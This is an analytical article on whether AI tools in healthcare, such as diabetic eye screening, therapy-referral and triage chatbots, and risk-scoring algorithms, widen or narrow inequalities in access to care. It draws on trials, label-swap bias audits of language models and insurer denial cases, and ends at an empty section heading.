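Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, and early treatment can usually prevent blindness. US guidelines therefore advise adults with diabetes to have their eyes examined every year. Doctors usually refer them to an eye specialist, which means a second appointment and journey, and many never go.

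LumineticsCore, which the US regulator authorized in 2018, screens patients for diabetic eye disease without a second trip. Clinic staff photograph the back of each eye, and software reports during the visit whether disease is present. Patients who test positive are referred to a specialist. If the result is negative, no eye doctor looks at the images. In the main trial in adults, the system detected 87 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it.

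*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial of this system among 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a US diabetes centre. Nearly half were on Medicaid and 35 percent were Black. The researchers randomly assigned 81 to an AI test on the spot and 83 to a referral, with a scripted explanation of why the test matters. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of the 82 (22 percent) analysed in the referral group.

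The 100 percent is not very surprising, because these patients had agreed to take part and had the test during the same visit. The 22 percent is more informative, since nearly four in five families did not complete a separate appointment even after a careful explanation.

It is less clear whether the AI narrowed a gap between groups. Before the trial, 38 percent of Black participants had never had a diabetic eye examination, compared with 7 percent of white participants. The figures were also 38 percent for Medicaid patients and 7 percent for everyone else. Much of this reflected how recently participants had been diagnosed with diabetes. But in the referral group, 10 of 32 Black participants completed the examination, compared with 6 of 42 white participants, and families earning under $50,000 completed it about as often as richer families. These numbers are small, but they show no disadvantage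 for poorer families that the AI could have removed. The trial is therefore good evidence that on-the-spot testing reaches everyone, but weak evidence about inequality.

The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of them (64 percent) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22 percent in the referral group, but the flagged patients had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had heard only that they were due for a check. Similar numbers saw a specialist, 16 flagged patients in the AI group and 18 patients in the referral group. The AI's advantage was in choosing whom to send, because none of those 18 had the disease.

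A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images put the software's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it catches) at 100 percent and its specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears) at 78.9 percent. By those figures, about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 did not. A false alarm is a much greater burden when a parent has to lose a day's pay to see a specialist than when the specialist is down the corridor. The nine patients who did not follow up were more often Black and on Medicaid, but nine people are far too few to support a conclusion.

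Later follow-up would show whether the flagged patients kept their sight. The same centre enrolled a successor group, ACCESS2, between July 2022 and April 2025, but *Neuroretinal Layer Thinning on OCT Imaging and Hemoglobin A1c in Youth*, a paper from that study, is about retinal thickness, not access to care.

### Johns Hopkins clinics with and without the camera

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) examines the same system in ordinary primary care. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large health system centred on Baltimore, began putting the cameras in some of its clinics in 2020. The researchers compared the share of diabetic patients who had an eye test in 2019 and in 2021, at clinics that got the AI and clinics that never did. Each year's data cover more than 17,000 patients.

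| Share with an eye test | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Commercial and other insurance | 43.1% | 52.5% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| Least deprived quarter of areas | 53.7% | 53.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
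| Most deprived quarter of areas | 45.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 38.4% |
| Preferred language not English | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, testing rose 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the other clinics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). At the AI clinics, the gap between commercially insured and Medicaid patients fell from 12.9 points to 8.7, and the ratio of their testing rates fell from 1.43 to 1.20. Patients from the most deprived areas caught up with those from the least deprived, whose rate did not change.

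Huang and colleagues instead highlight the gap between Asian and Black patients, which shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. That result is based on about 200 Asian patients in each year. Black and white patients started level at these clinics, and Black patients finished six points ahead. Patients who preferred another language gained about 3 points while English speakers gained about 9, which opened a gap that had hardly existed. However, only 130 patients who preferred another language attended the AI clinics in 2021, and chance could explain the difference.

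Hopkins did not choose the clinics at random. In 2021, people were avoiding extra appointments because of the pandemic, which probably made a test without a second trip more valuable than usual. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company that makes the system, is an author of both this study and the ACCESS trial.

One reason for the result is where the health system chose to put the cameras. Patients at the AI clinics had an average household income of about $63,000 in 2019, compared with $90,000 at the other clinics, so the tool had greater reach among poorer patients from the start. The inverse equity hypothesis predicts the opposite pattern. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports, however, that across the US, clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities lag in adopting the same tool.

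### A chatbot that helps people ask for therapy

NHS Talking Therapies, England's free service for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves through a website. Some local services have replaced the usual form with Limbic Access, a chatbot. It collects contact details, checks eligibility, asks standard questions about symptoms and attaches the answers to the patient's record for the clinician who does the assessment (*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*).

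Johanna Habicht and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, evaluated the chatbot in 2024 across 28 services and about 129,400 referred patients. They matched 14 services that had the chatbot with 14 that used an ordinary online form. In the three months after launch, referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the chatbot services and from 30,425 to 32,240, or 6 percent, at the matched services. The researchers report the first rise as 15 percent, although the two counts give 17.5 percent. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access* reviews the study.

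The increase was larger among minorities. At the chatbot services, referrals rose 39 percent among Asian patients and 40 percent among Black patients, compared with 8 and 4 percent at the others. Referrals of non-binary people rose 179 percent, though rises that large usually start from small numbers. These groups had been less likely to refer themselves. In south London, the odds of self-referral rather than referral through a general practitioner (GP) were about a third lower for Asian and Black African patients than for White British patients, according to *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*.

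Why it worked is less clear. Some patients liked not dealing with a human, but Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the ordinary form doesn't involve one either. She suggests that the chatbot's encouraging prompts kept people going through a long list of upsetting questions.

Sin's larger worry is that more referrals without more therapists may only move the bottleneck. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times, but they looked at only three months. Nationally, according to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, 1.8 million people received a referral in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first assessment and fewer than 700,000 came to a second session, which is the first with their own therapist. If the chatbot's extra patients dropped out at the same rate, the roughly 3,500 referrals beyond the trend at the matched services would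 lead to about 2,400 assessments and fewer than 1,400 people starting therapy. Nobody has published whether the Asian and Black patients among them stayed as long as the rest. Sin adds that the people most in need are often the least able to use a website.

### Before the specialist in China

Many Chinese patients go straight to a large hospital without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter and only a few minutes with them. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that writes a report in place of the letter. Patients talk to it on a phone for about three and a half minutes. The report covers their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and specialists read it in about 15 seconds.

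The trial took place at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients in the final analysis. Researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot PreA alone, to use it with an assistant's help, or to see the doctor without using it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA alone, 28.7 percent shorter than the 4.41 minutes without it. Patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale) and thought the doctor more attentive. Having an assistant's help with PreA made no difference to these results.

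More than a third of the patients earned under 2,000 yuan a month, and 15 percent had at most a primary school education. Consultations got shorter at every level of income and schooling. The only difference by income was that the highest earners reported no significant improvement in how attentive they thought the doctor was. They may have felt well attended to already, or their group, about 450 people across three arms, may have been too small to show a gain.

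It is unclear whether any of this counts as more expert attention. Each patient got 76 seconds less of a specialist's time, while the hospital gained capacity to see more patients. Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial, though that comparison was not randomized. The specialists rated PreA's reports far above the control reports, but, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* notes, the control reports contained only age and sex. Tao and colleagues did not measure whether patients got better, but they found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of patients with and without PreA, which suggests that doctors reached similar decisions faster.

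In a side experiment, the team trained a second version of PreA on 515 consultations recorded in rural clinics and urban health centres, most of them in low-income provinces. Expert raters gave this version 2.47 out of 5 for diagnosis, against 4.67 for the original. It offered no diagnosis in 30 percent of the simulated cases, failed to suggest tests in 39 percent, and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone. An AI trained on the care that poor patients now receive may therefore reproduce its faults.

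Some of the same researchers ran a companion trial outside hospitals, reported in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59 percent of them rural. Everyone consulted a chatbot called P&P Care, and a randomly chosen half first received short videos on how to talk to it. The trial had no ordinary-care group, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded, so it measures the effect of the videos and not of the chatbot.

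Raters who did not know who had seen the videos scored each person's awareness of their own health needs from the conversation. The average was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger ones (0.76 against 0.38), but participants in rural areas, which the chatbot was meant for, gained less than urban ones (0.53 against 0.73). Li and colleagues also write that rural and urban scores were closer together with the videos, which is only possible if rural participants scored higher without them.

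For a rough comparison with doctors, the researchers graded 110 recorded consultations from clinics and health centres. P&P Care with the videos scored 4.13 for diagnosis and the clinicians scored 2.86. However, the clinicians had examined the patient in 39 percent of those visits, which a chatbot cannot do, and the raters again judged only the words. In a pilot, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas could finish a consultation because of poor connections. After engineers reworked the system, the trial lost 1.7 percent of rural participants and 1.0 percent of urban ones to network failures.

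### Online requests in English general practice

In England, patients can describe a problem on their practice's online form, and staff decide who gets a call, a visit or a written reply. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. That month, a new rule required practices to keep their forms open throughout the working day. The UK government's *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients* reports that 98.7 percent of practices take online requests.

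People in deprived areas use online consultation forms less. Fonseca, MacKenna and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems or Remote Consulting in England*, analysed 2019 and 2020 records from practices covering about 24 million people. Patients from deprived areas made up 15.7 percent of those with an online consultation and 20.0 percent of those with any GP consultation. Online users were also more often female, White and aged 18 to 40. These data are old and come mostly from the first pandemic year, but *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, a dashboard of figures for February 2026, still shows a gap by deprivation, described there as the inverse care law in action. Since illness is more common in deprived areas, even equal use would fall short of need.

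Lower use of the online form harms patients only if the form gets people seen sooner than phoning does. Practices can prevent this by having receptionists enter phone requests into the same queue. The Health Foundation, a British charity, studied 146 practices and concluded that a blended approach of this kind can reduce digital exclusion. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026), ministers point out that patients can still phone or visit in person, but those routes can be slower.

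Most electronic visits involve little or no AI yet. Practices would like it to sort requests by urgency and send them to the right person. Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues interviewed staff and patients at 14 English practices for *Seven Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care Electronic Visits*. Most patients accepted AI sorting if a clinician kept oversight and help came faster. One 73-year-old man worried that the software would tell somebody having a heart attack to rest at home because they "didn't express themselves very well". A receptionist on the phone might hear that the caller was short of breath. People who write little, or write in a second language, would face most of that risk.

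### Searching records at a safety-net hospital

Record review should suit poorer patients, because missed follow-up is common among them, but evaluations that report who benefited are hard to find. Zuckerberg San Francisco General, the city's public hospital, has published one on heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and patients often return to hospital within weeks. Its staff built a tool into the electronic record that identifies these patients, estimates their risk of readmission and shows clinicians which recommended steps are missing. In a 2024 paper in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, they reported that readmissions fell from about 28 percent to about 24 percent, and that the rate among Black patients, which had been higher, fell to that of other patients.

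The hospital compared results before and after introducing the software, without a control group, and changed other parts of its heart-failure care at the same time, so the software's share of the improvement is unknown. The improvement helped the hospital keep about $7 million in performance-based funding. For a safety-net provider, this funding may determine whether a tool is kept past its first year and whether staff have time to phone the patients it flags.

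### When everybody who comes gets the AI

The programmes so far have reached some groups more than others. Some screening programmes avoid this by building the AI into a service that is free to everyone.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, enrolled nearly 106,000 women at routine breast screening. In one half, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-scoring images while two read the high-scoring ones. In the other, two radiologists read every image, as is usual in Europe. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI half and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI half. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common in the AI half (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain).

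Women in MASAI did not pay for the software or have to ask for it, unlike the American women who are charged $40 for an AI review. A national programme of this kind would reach rich and poor alike among women who attend. MASAI enrolled only women who attended, so it provides no evidence about those who stay away, and a better reading does not help them. The hours radiologists save could be used to reach these women or for something else.

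Tuberculosis screening starts with poor people, because the disease is concentrated among them. Chest X-rays detect it well, but many clinics have an X-ray machine and nobody trained to read the images. Software can score each X-ray, and people who score above a chosen threshold get a sputum test to confirm or rule out the disease. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. In a randomized trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, adults with a cough who had HIV testing and a computer-read X-ray began tuberculosis treatment after a median of 1 day, compared with 11 days under usual care. A low threshold finds more disease but uses more sputum tests, so a clinic short of test cartridges will set it high and miss people.

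### After the positive result

A test helps only patients who go on to treatment, and every programme that tracked this lost many patients before treatment. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, collected attendance rates for eye appointments after AI or human grading.

| Where | Attended after AI | Attended in the comparison group |
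|---|---|---|
| ACCESS trial, US | 64% (16 of 25) | 22% (18 of 82) |
| Primary care clinic, US | 55% (51 of 92) | 19% (182 of 974) |
| Primary care and diabetes clinics, US | 35% (99 of 279) | 12% (14 of 117) |
| Randomized trial, Rwanda | 51% (70 of 136) | 40% (55 of 139) |

Rahmati and colleagues pool six studies into an odds ratio of 1.89 in favour of AI. That figure deserves little weight because it combines two different outcomes, attending a specialist and having a test. It is also lower than their separate results for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), whereas a consistent average would fall between them. The Hopkins clinics had far more patients than the other studies and seem to dominate the pooled result.

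A trial in Rwanda gives the cleanest evidence, because software had already flagged everyone in it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes how researchers screened 827 people with diabetes and randomly assigned the 275 who needed referral to receive either an immediate AI result or later advice based on a human's grading of the images. Immediate results raised attendance by 12 percentage points, and rural patients were more likely to attend than urban ones. Nearly half of those given an immediate result still did not attend. Rahmati and colleagues judge the trial's dropout high enough to put its result in some doubt.

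Poorer patients face the greatest obstacles to attending appointments. *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management* reports that people on Medicaid in the US have more trouble getting an eye appointment than people with private insurance, and that people in rural areas travel long distances for one. Only a fifth of federally funded community health centres have an eye professional on site. In Thailand's national programme, software read the images of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites about as accurately as retina specialists, but *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* lists referral capacity among the main limits on what such screening can achieve. Tuberculosis drugs are usually free, but the World Health Organization estimates that about half of patients' households lose more than a fifth of a year's income to travel,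 food and missed work.

The Hopkins figures can be used to illustrate how unequal follow-up could undo a gain in testing. Between 2019 and 2021, the AI clinics tested 13.6 more of every 100 Medicaid patients and 9.4 more of every 100 commercially insured patients. Suppose that a fifth of the extra tests are positive, and that half of the Medicaid patients and four-fifths of the commercially insured patients who test positive then reach an eye doctor. These rates are invented but plausible. About 1.4 more of every 100 Medicaid patients would reach an eye doctor, compared with 1.5 more of every 100 commercially insured patients. The gap in testing would have narrowed by about four percentage points, while the gap in care would have grown very slightly.

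Huang and colleagues did not measure follow-up after a positive result but say that researchers should. Most of the cost-effectiveness studies covered by *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* assume that patients attend equally often after AI and human grading, or leave attendance out. The remedies for missed follow-up are mostly ordinary, such as booking the appointment before the patient leaves, paying the bus fare, or bringing the eye doctor to the clinic one day a month.

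### How often trials report results by group

Few AI trials report enough to check which groups benefited. A 2022 review in *JAMA Network Open* by Deborah Plana and colleagues found that only 11 of 41 randomized trials of machine learning in health care reported participants' race or ethnicity. Even fewer probably had enough patients to compare results between groups.

The evidence on AI triage is thinner. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies, 19 of them in emergency departments or hospitals. The three from primary care used written cases or interviews, and none used data from real patients in routine general practice. Few studies of triage tools separate their results by age, ethnicity, language or income, and fewer report how often the tool wrongly tells people in each group that they can wait, which is the most important error.

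Alamoudi and colleagues suggest, as a working rule, that a tool's owners should review and correct it if its sensitivity differs by more than 5 percentage points between groups. To reliably distinguish a sensitivity of 90 percent from one of 85 percent, researchers need about 680 urgent cases in each group. If one request in fifty is urgent, that means 34,000 requests per group, which is more than nearly any trial can collect but easily available in a country that handles eight million a month.

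England can also link those requests to patients' later care. Fonseca and colleagues worked on OpenSAFELY, a secure platform that lets approved researchers analyse the records of almost every practice, including data on deprivation and ethnicity. The weak point is the data that practices enter. In December 2020, the median practice recorded 0.9 online consultations per 1,000 patients and the top tenth recorded at least 36. This spread probably reflects differences in record-keeping as much as differences in use. Practices will have to record in a standard way which requests software sorted, and the urgency it assigned to each, before anyone can compare the errors made on rich and poor patients.

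## Audits of the algorithms that decide who is seen first

Researchers can audit a triage tool directly, without waiting for better records, to find out whether it treats groups differently. In a label-swap audit, they change only the description of who the patient is, keep every medical fact the same, and see whether the tool's advice changes. They can also check whether real patients who received the same score from the tool were equally ill.

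A tool that doesn't take race or income as inputs will always pass an audit that only swaps those labels. It can still rank poorer patients too low by using data that reflect poverty, such as how much care a person has had. Comparing its scores with how sick patients are can reveal this, as it did in a well-known medical audit.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Members get specially trained nurses and extra primary care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use software to pick candidates. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used algorithm that gave each patient a risk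 score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile became candidates automatically, while the decision for those between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended partly on their doctors.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical histories. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

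The disparity arose because the algorithm's designers had trained it to predict each patient's future health care costs. They chose costs because sicker people usually cost more and cost data are easy to obtain. The predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients, but Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients because they received less treatment.

An algorithm that assigns nurses to patients by predicted cost gives less expert attention to people who have had less of it. Suppose two people have the same diabetes and heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every three months and costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, sees a doctor once and costs $5,000. The algorithm correctly predicts that the second person will cost less next year, so it assigns the nurse to the first.

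Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm selected automatically. According to NIHCM, a US health research foundation, the researchers estimated the share without bias by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share to 46.5 percent. The estimate depends on how the researchers measured health, mainly by counting chronic conditions, and all the patients came from one academic hospital.

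Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of the patients selected. A hospital that compared these two figures would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to build a version that predicted a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 86 percent. That figure comes from recalculated scores and does not measure how many more Black patients got a nurse.

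New York State's regulators named the product as Impact Pro and wrote to its owner, UnitedHealth Group, in October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. UnitedHealth replied, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed how well the model predicted cost, but their criticism was that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers offered other organisations free help in removing such bias.

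Predicting costs more accurately can worsen disparities in who is seen first. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares an AI model called Franklin with the formula Medicare uses to predict patients' costs. The Medicare formula put 12.2 percent of Hispanic patients in the lowest-cost tenth, while Franklin put 22.9 percent there, close to the actual 23.1 percent. The share rose from 10.1 to 15.8 percent for Black patients and fell from 9.6 to 8.8 percent for white patients. Franklin is designed to predict spending, not for triage, but if a hospital used it to measure need, it would place nearly twice as many Hispanic patients in the bottom tenth of the list as the Medicare formula would. Some of them may be healthier than average, but spending data cannot show which ones.

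### What LLMs advise when only the description changes

An LLM isn't told to predict cost, but it learns from text that contains people's prejudices. In a label-swap audit published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The LLMs produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six from each LLM for each version of each case.

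Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from the researchers' own institution, reports that the LLMs recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. The symptoms were identical, so this difference is an example of the inverse care law.

Other differences gave disadvantaged patients more care, but not better care. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that LLMs were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that LLMs suggested mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was medically justified.

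With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of each difference matters more than its significance. Mount Sinai describes the changes in advice as occasional.

A Chinese audit found a different pattern. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases to three Chinese LLMs, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each of the 32 combinations 25 times per LLM. They found no significant difference in recommendations for scans. This may be because the LLMs were different, or because 19 cases are too few to detect a difference that 1,000 cases could reveal.

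The Chinese LLMs recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, mostly because of Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as potential refusals to treat, since Chinese hospitals may lose money on patients who can't pay. The models gave low-income patients this advice only 0.8 points more often than high-income ones. But few people in China lack insurance, so the smaller income difference could affect more patients.

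Changing the patient's background also altered how highly the LLMs ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently benefited. In one case of panic attack, Qwen listed the right diagnosis among its top three 98 percent of the time for patients with little education and 31 percent of the time for university graduates.

### Who comes first in the emergency department

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested triage directly in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They took real emergency department records from a set of 205 patients and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven LLMs rated each version from 1 (needs immediate help) to 5 (not urgent). US triage guidelines have no rule for adjusting the rating by race or sex, so all 12 versions should have received the same rating.

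Five of the seven LLMs showed a statistically significant difference by race. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had the widest gap between any two of the 12 combinations of sex and race. The gap shrank when the researchers told the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Average urgency rating by GPT-4o mini (lower is more urgent) | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
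| White men | 3.05 | 2.74 |
| White women | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| Black men | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| Native Hawaiian women | 2.38 | 2.51 |

The gap between white men and Native Hawaiian women was two-thirds of an urgency level, enough to change who waits. Lee and colleagues write that all seven LLMs gave white men the lowest priority, but their results show this for only two, with a tie in a third model. They find the low priority for white men puzzling because it runs against the usual disparities in health care, and they suggest that companies may have overcorrected in trying to stop LLMs from being prejudiced.

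OpenAI's o3-mini, a model built to reason before answering, showed no significant bias in the test, but it may still leave too many seriously ill people waiting. In a separate comparison, it rated 43 percent of patients as less urgent than nurses had, against 32 percent for GPT-4o. The nurses may have made mistakes, but o3-mini also underrated the urgency of more patients than GPT-4o did in the two datasets with more reliable answers.

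### Spelling and style

Patients' writing can reveal their background even when they don't state it. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs can be biased against people who write in African American English, a bias that is harder to detect than one triggered by an explicit label.

In a 2025 paper, *The Medium is the Message*, Abinitha Gourabathina, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues at MIT tested whether the writing style of patients' messages affects the advice LLMs give. They altered the messages without changing the medical content, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces, slang or hesitant phrases. These changes made LLMs roughly 7 to 9 percent more likely to tell patients to manage at home instead of seeking care. Women were more likely than men to be given this advice wrongly.

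If AI sorts the requests that patients send through online forms, like those in general practice in England, it could tell a person who types on an old phone in a second language to stay at home more often than it tells a retired lawyer with the same chest pain.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of these tools point out that people are biased too, as Obermeyer himself told *Scientific American*. Research on emergency triage by nurses gives them some support. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Dana Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Nurses rated about 3.3 percent of patients as less urgent than they turned out to be, and the risk was 18.5 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients, or roughly six more cases per 1,000 patients.

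Researchers seldom put clinicians and AI through the same audit. A nurse who sees the same case 12 times with a different race each time will notice, so label-swap audits are far easier to run on software. Omar and colleagues compared the LLMs' advice with doctors' judgement, which shows where the LLMs departed from good practice but not whether doctors would have been less biased with real patients. Writing style may affect clinicians less than it affects LLMs. Ghassemi has said that in follow-up work, the changes that misled the LLMs did not affect clinicians' accuracy.

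Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The cost algorithm supports this argument, since changing one formula removed most of the measured bias. The doctors who could overrule the algorithm had corrected only a small part of it. But nobody knew about the bias until someone obtained the scores and the patients' records. Eight large insurers declined to comment on the findings when Scientific American asked.

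LLMs are harder to correct because they have no single target to change. In Omar and colleagues' audit, instructions to avoid bias reduced it in 67 percent of cases for GPT-4o. In Lee and colleagues' test, step-by-step reasoning reduced the differences, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still rated patients differently by race. Hiding the patient's background is only a partial fix, because sex and ancestry sometimes matter medically. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that bias is widespread and that instructions and other corrections are promising but still need proper testing.

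Audits also go out of date quickly. Lee and colleagues published their study in June 2026, but the newest model in its bias audit was o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Researchers have extended the method to individual specialties, such as digestive disease (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*) and dizziness (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*). But a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, which might have less bias or a different bias. Lee and colleagues needed only 2,280 short scenarios per model, so a hospital could repeat such an audit with each update.

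### How much of the bias reaches patients

A label-swap audit can overstate the harm to patients. In the test cases, the patient is labeled rich or poor, whereas a real record more often contains an insurance type or an address. Clinicians can also reject the advice. In the Nigerian trial, health workers followed only about a third of the LLM's suggestions. If doctors followed the Chinese LLMs' referral advice at the same rate, the 4.5-point difference for uninsured patients would shrink to about 1.5 points. Clinicians can't reduce the difference in this way where software orders the queue by itself.

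The same audit can also understate the harm, because it gives rich and poor patients identical notes. A poorer patient often has a shorter visit and a thinner record, so the AI has less information to work with even if it isn't prejudiced. Clinicians can add bias too, as primary care doctors did when the same image-reading AI helped them less with dark skin. None of the three LLM audits followed patients. To measure the effect on care, researchers would have to compare a working tool's decisions with how ill the patients were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

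US law gives hospitals a reason to audit these algorithms. The Section 1557 rule on decision-support tools also covers paper triage flowcharts and tools that judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. HHS (2026), the US health department, announced that a federal court has since struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity. The law protects people by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not by income, so a tool that ordered more scans for the rich would break it only if it also disadvantaged people by one of those characteristics.

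### Software that helps to refuse care

Insurers use algorithms to decide when care should stop. About half of Medicare patients are in Medicare Advantage, plans run by private insurers, and Black, Hispanic and low-income patients are more likely to be in one. Ross and Herman explain in an investigation for the health news site STAT that these plans often cost less up front than traditional Medicare combined with supplemental coverage, but give the insurer more freedom to restrict services. Insurers have bought companies that predict how much therapy patients will need and when they can leave a nursing home. UnitedHealth owns one of the biggest, NaviHealth, whose tool is called nH Predict.

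Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she was in pain and could not dress herself or push a walker. She spent her savings to stay. A richer patient could have paid more easily, and a poorer one would probably have gone home.

Families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors, and that more than 90 percent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides carers and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. Patients have filed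 a similar suit against Humana in Kentucky.

The 90 percent figure is the share of appeals that patients win, not the tool's error rate. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Those who do probably have the strongest cases. If 2 in 1,000 patients appeal and 90 percent of them win, successful appeals would reveal fewer than 2 mistakes per 1,000 refusals. The true number could be far higher, since most patients with a good case never appeal, but we can't calculate it from these figures.

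A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans refused 22.7 percent of requests in 2022 for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9 percent in 2020. This does not prove that software was responsible. Blumenthal (2025) complains in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* that regulators still lack the data they need to determine AI's role in refusals.

According to Blumenthal, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has confirmed that it is illegal to give predictive software the authority to deny care. A person must make the decision, but the law does not ensure that the person spends much time on it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a system that flagged payment requests for rejection, had refused more than 300,000 requests over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

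### Medicare's WISeR pilot

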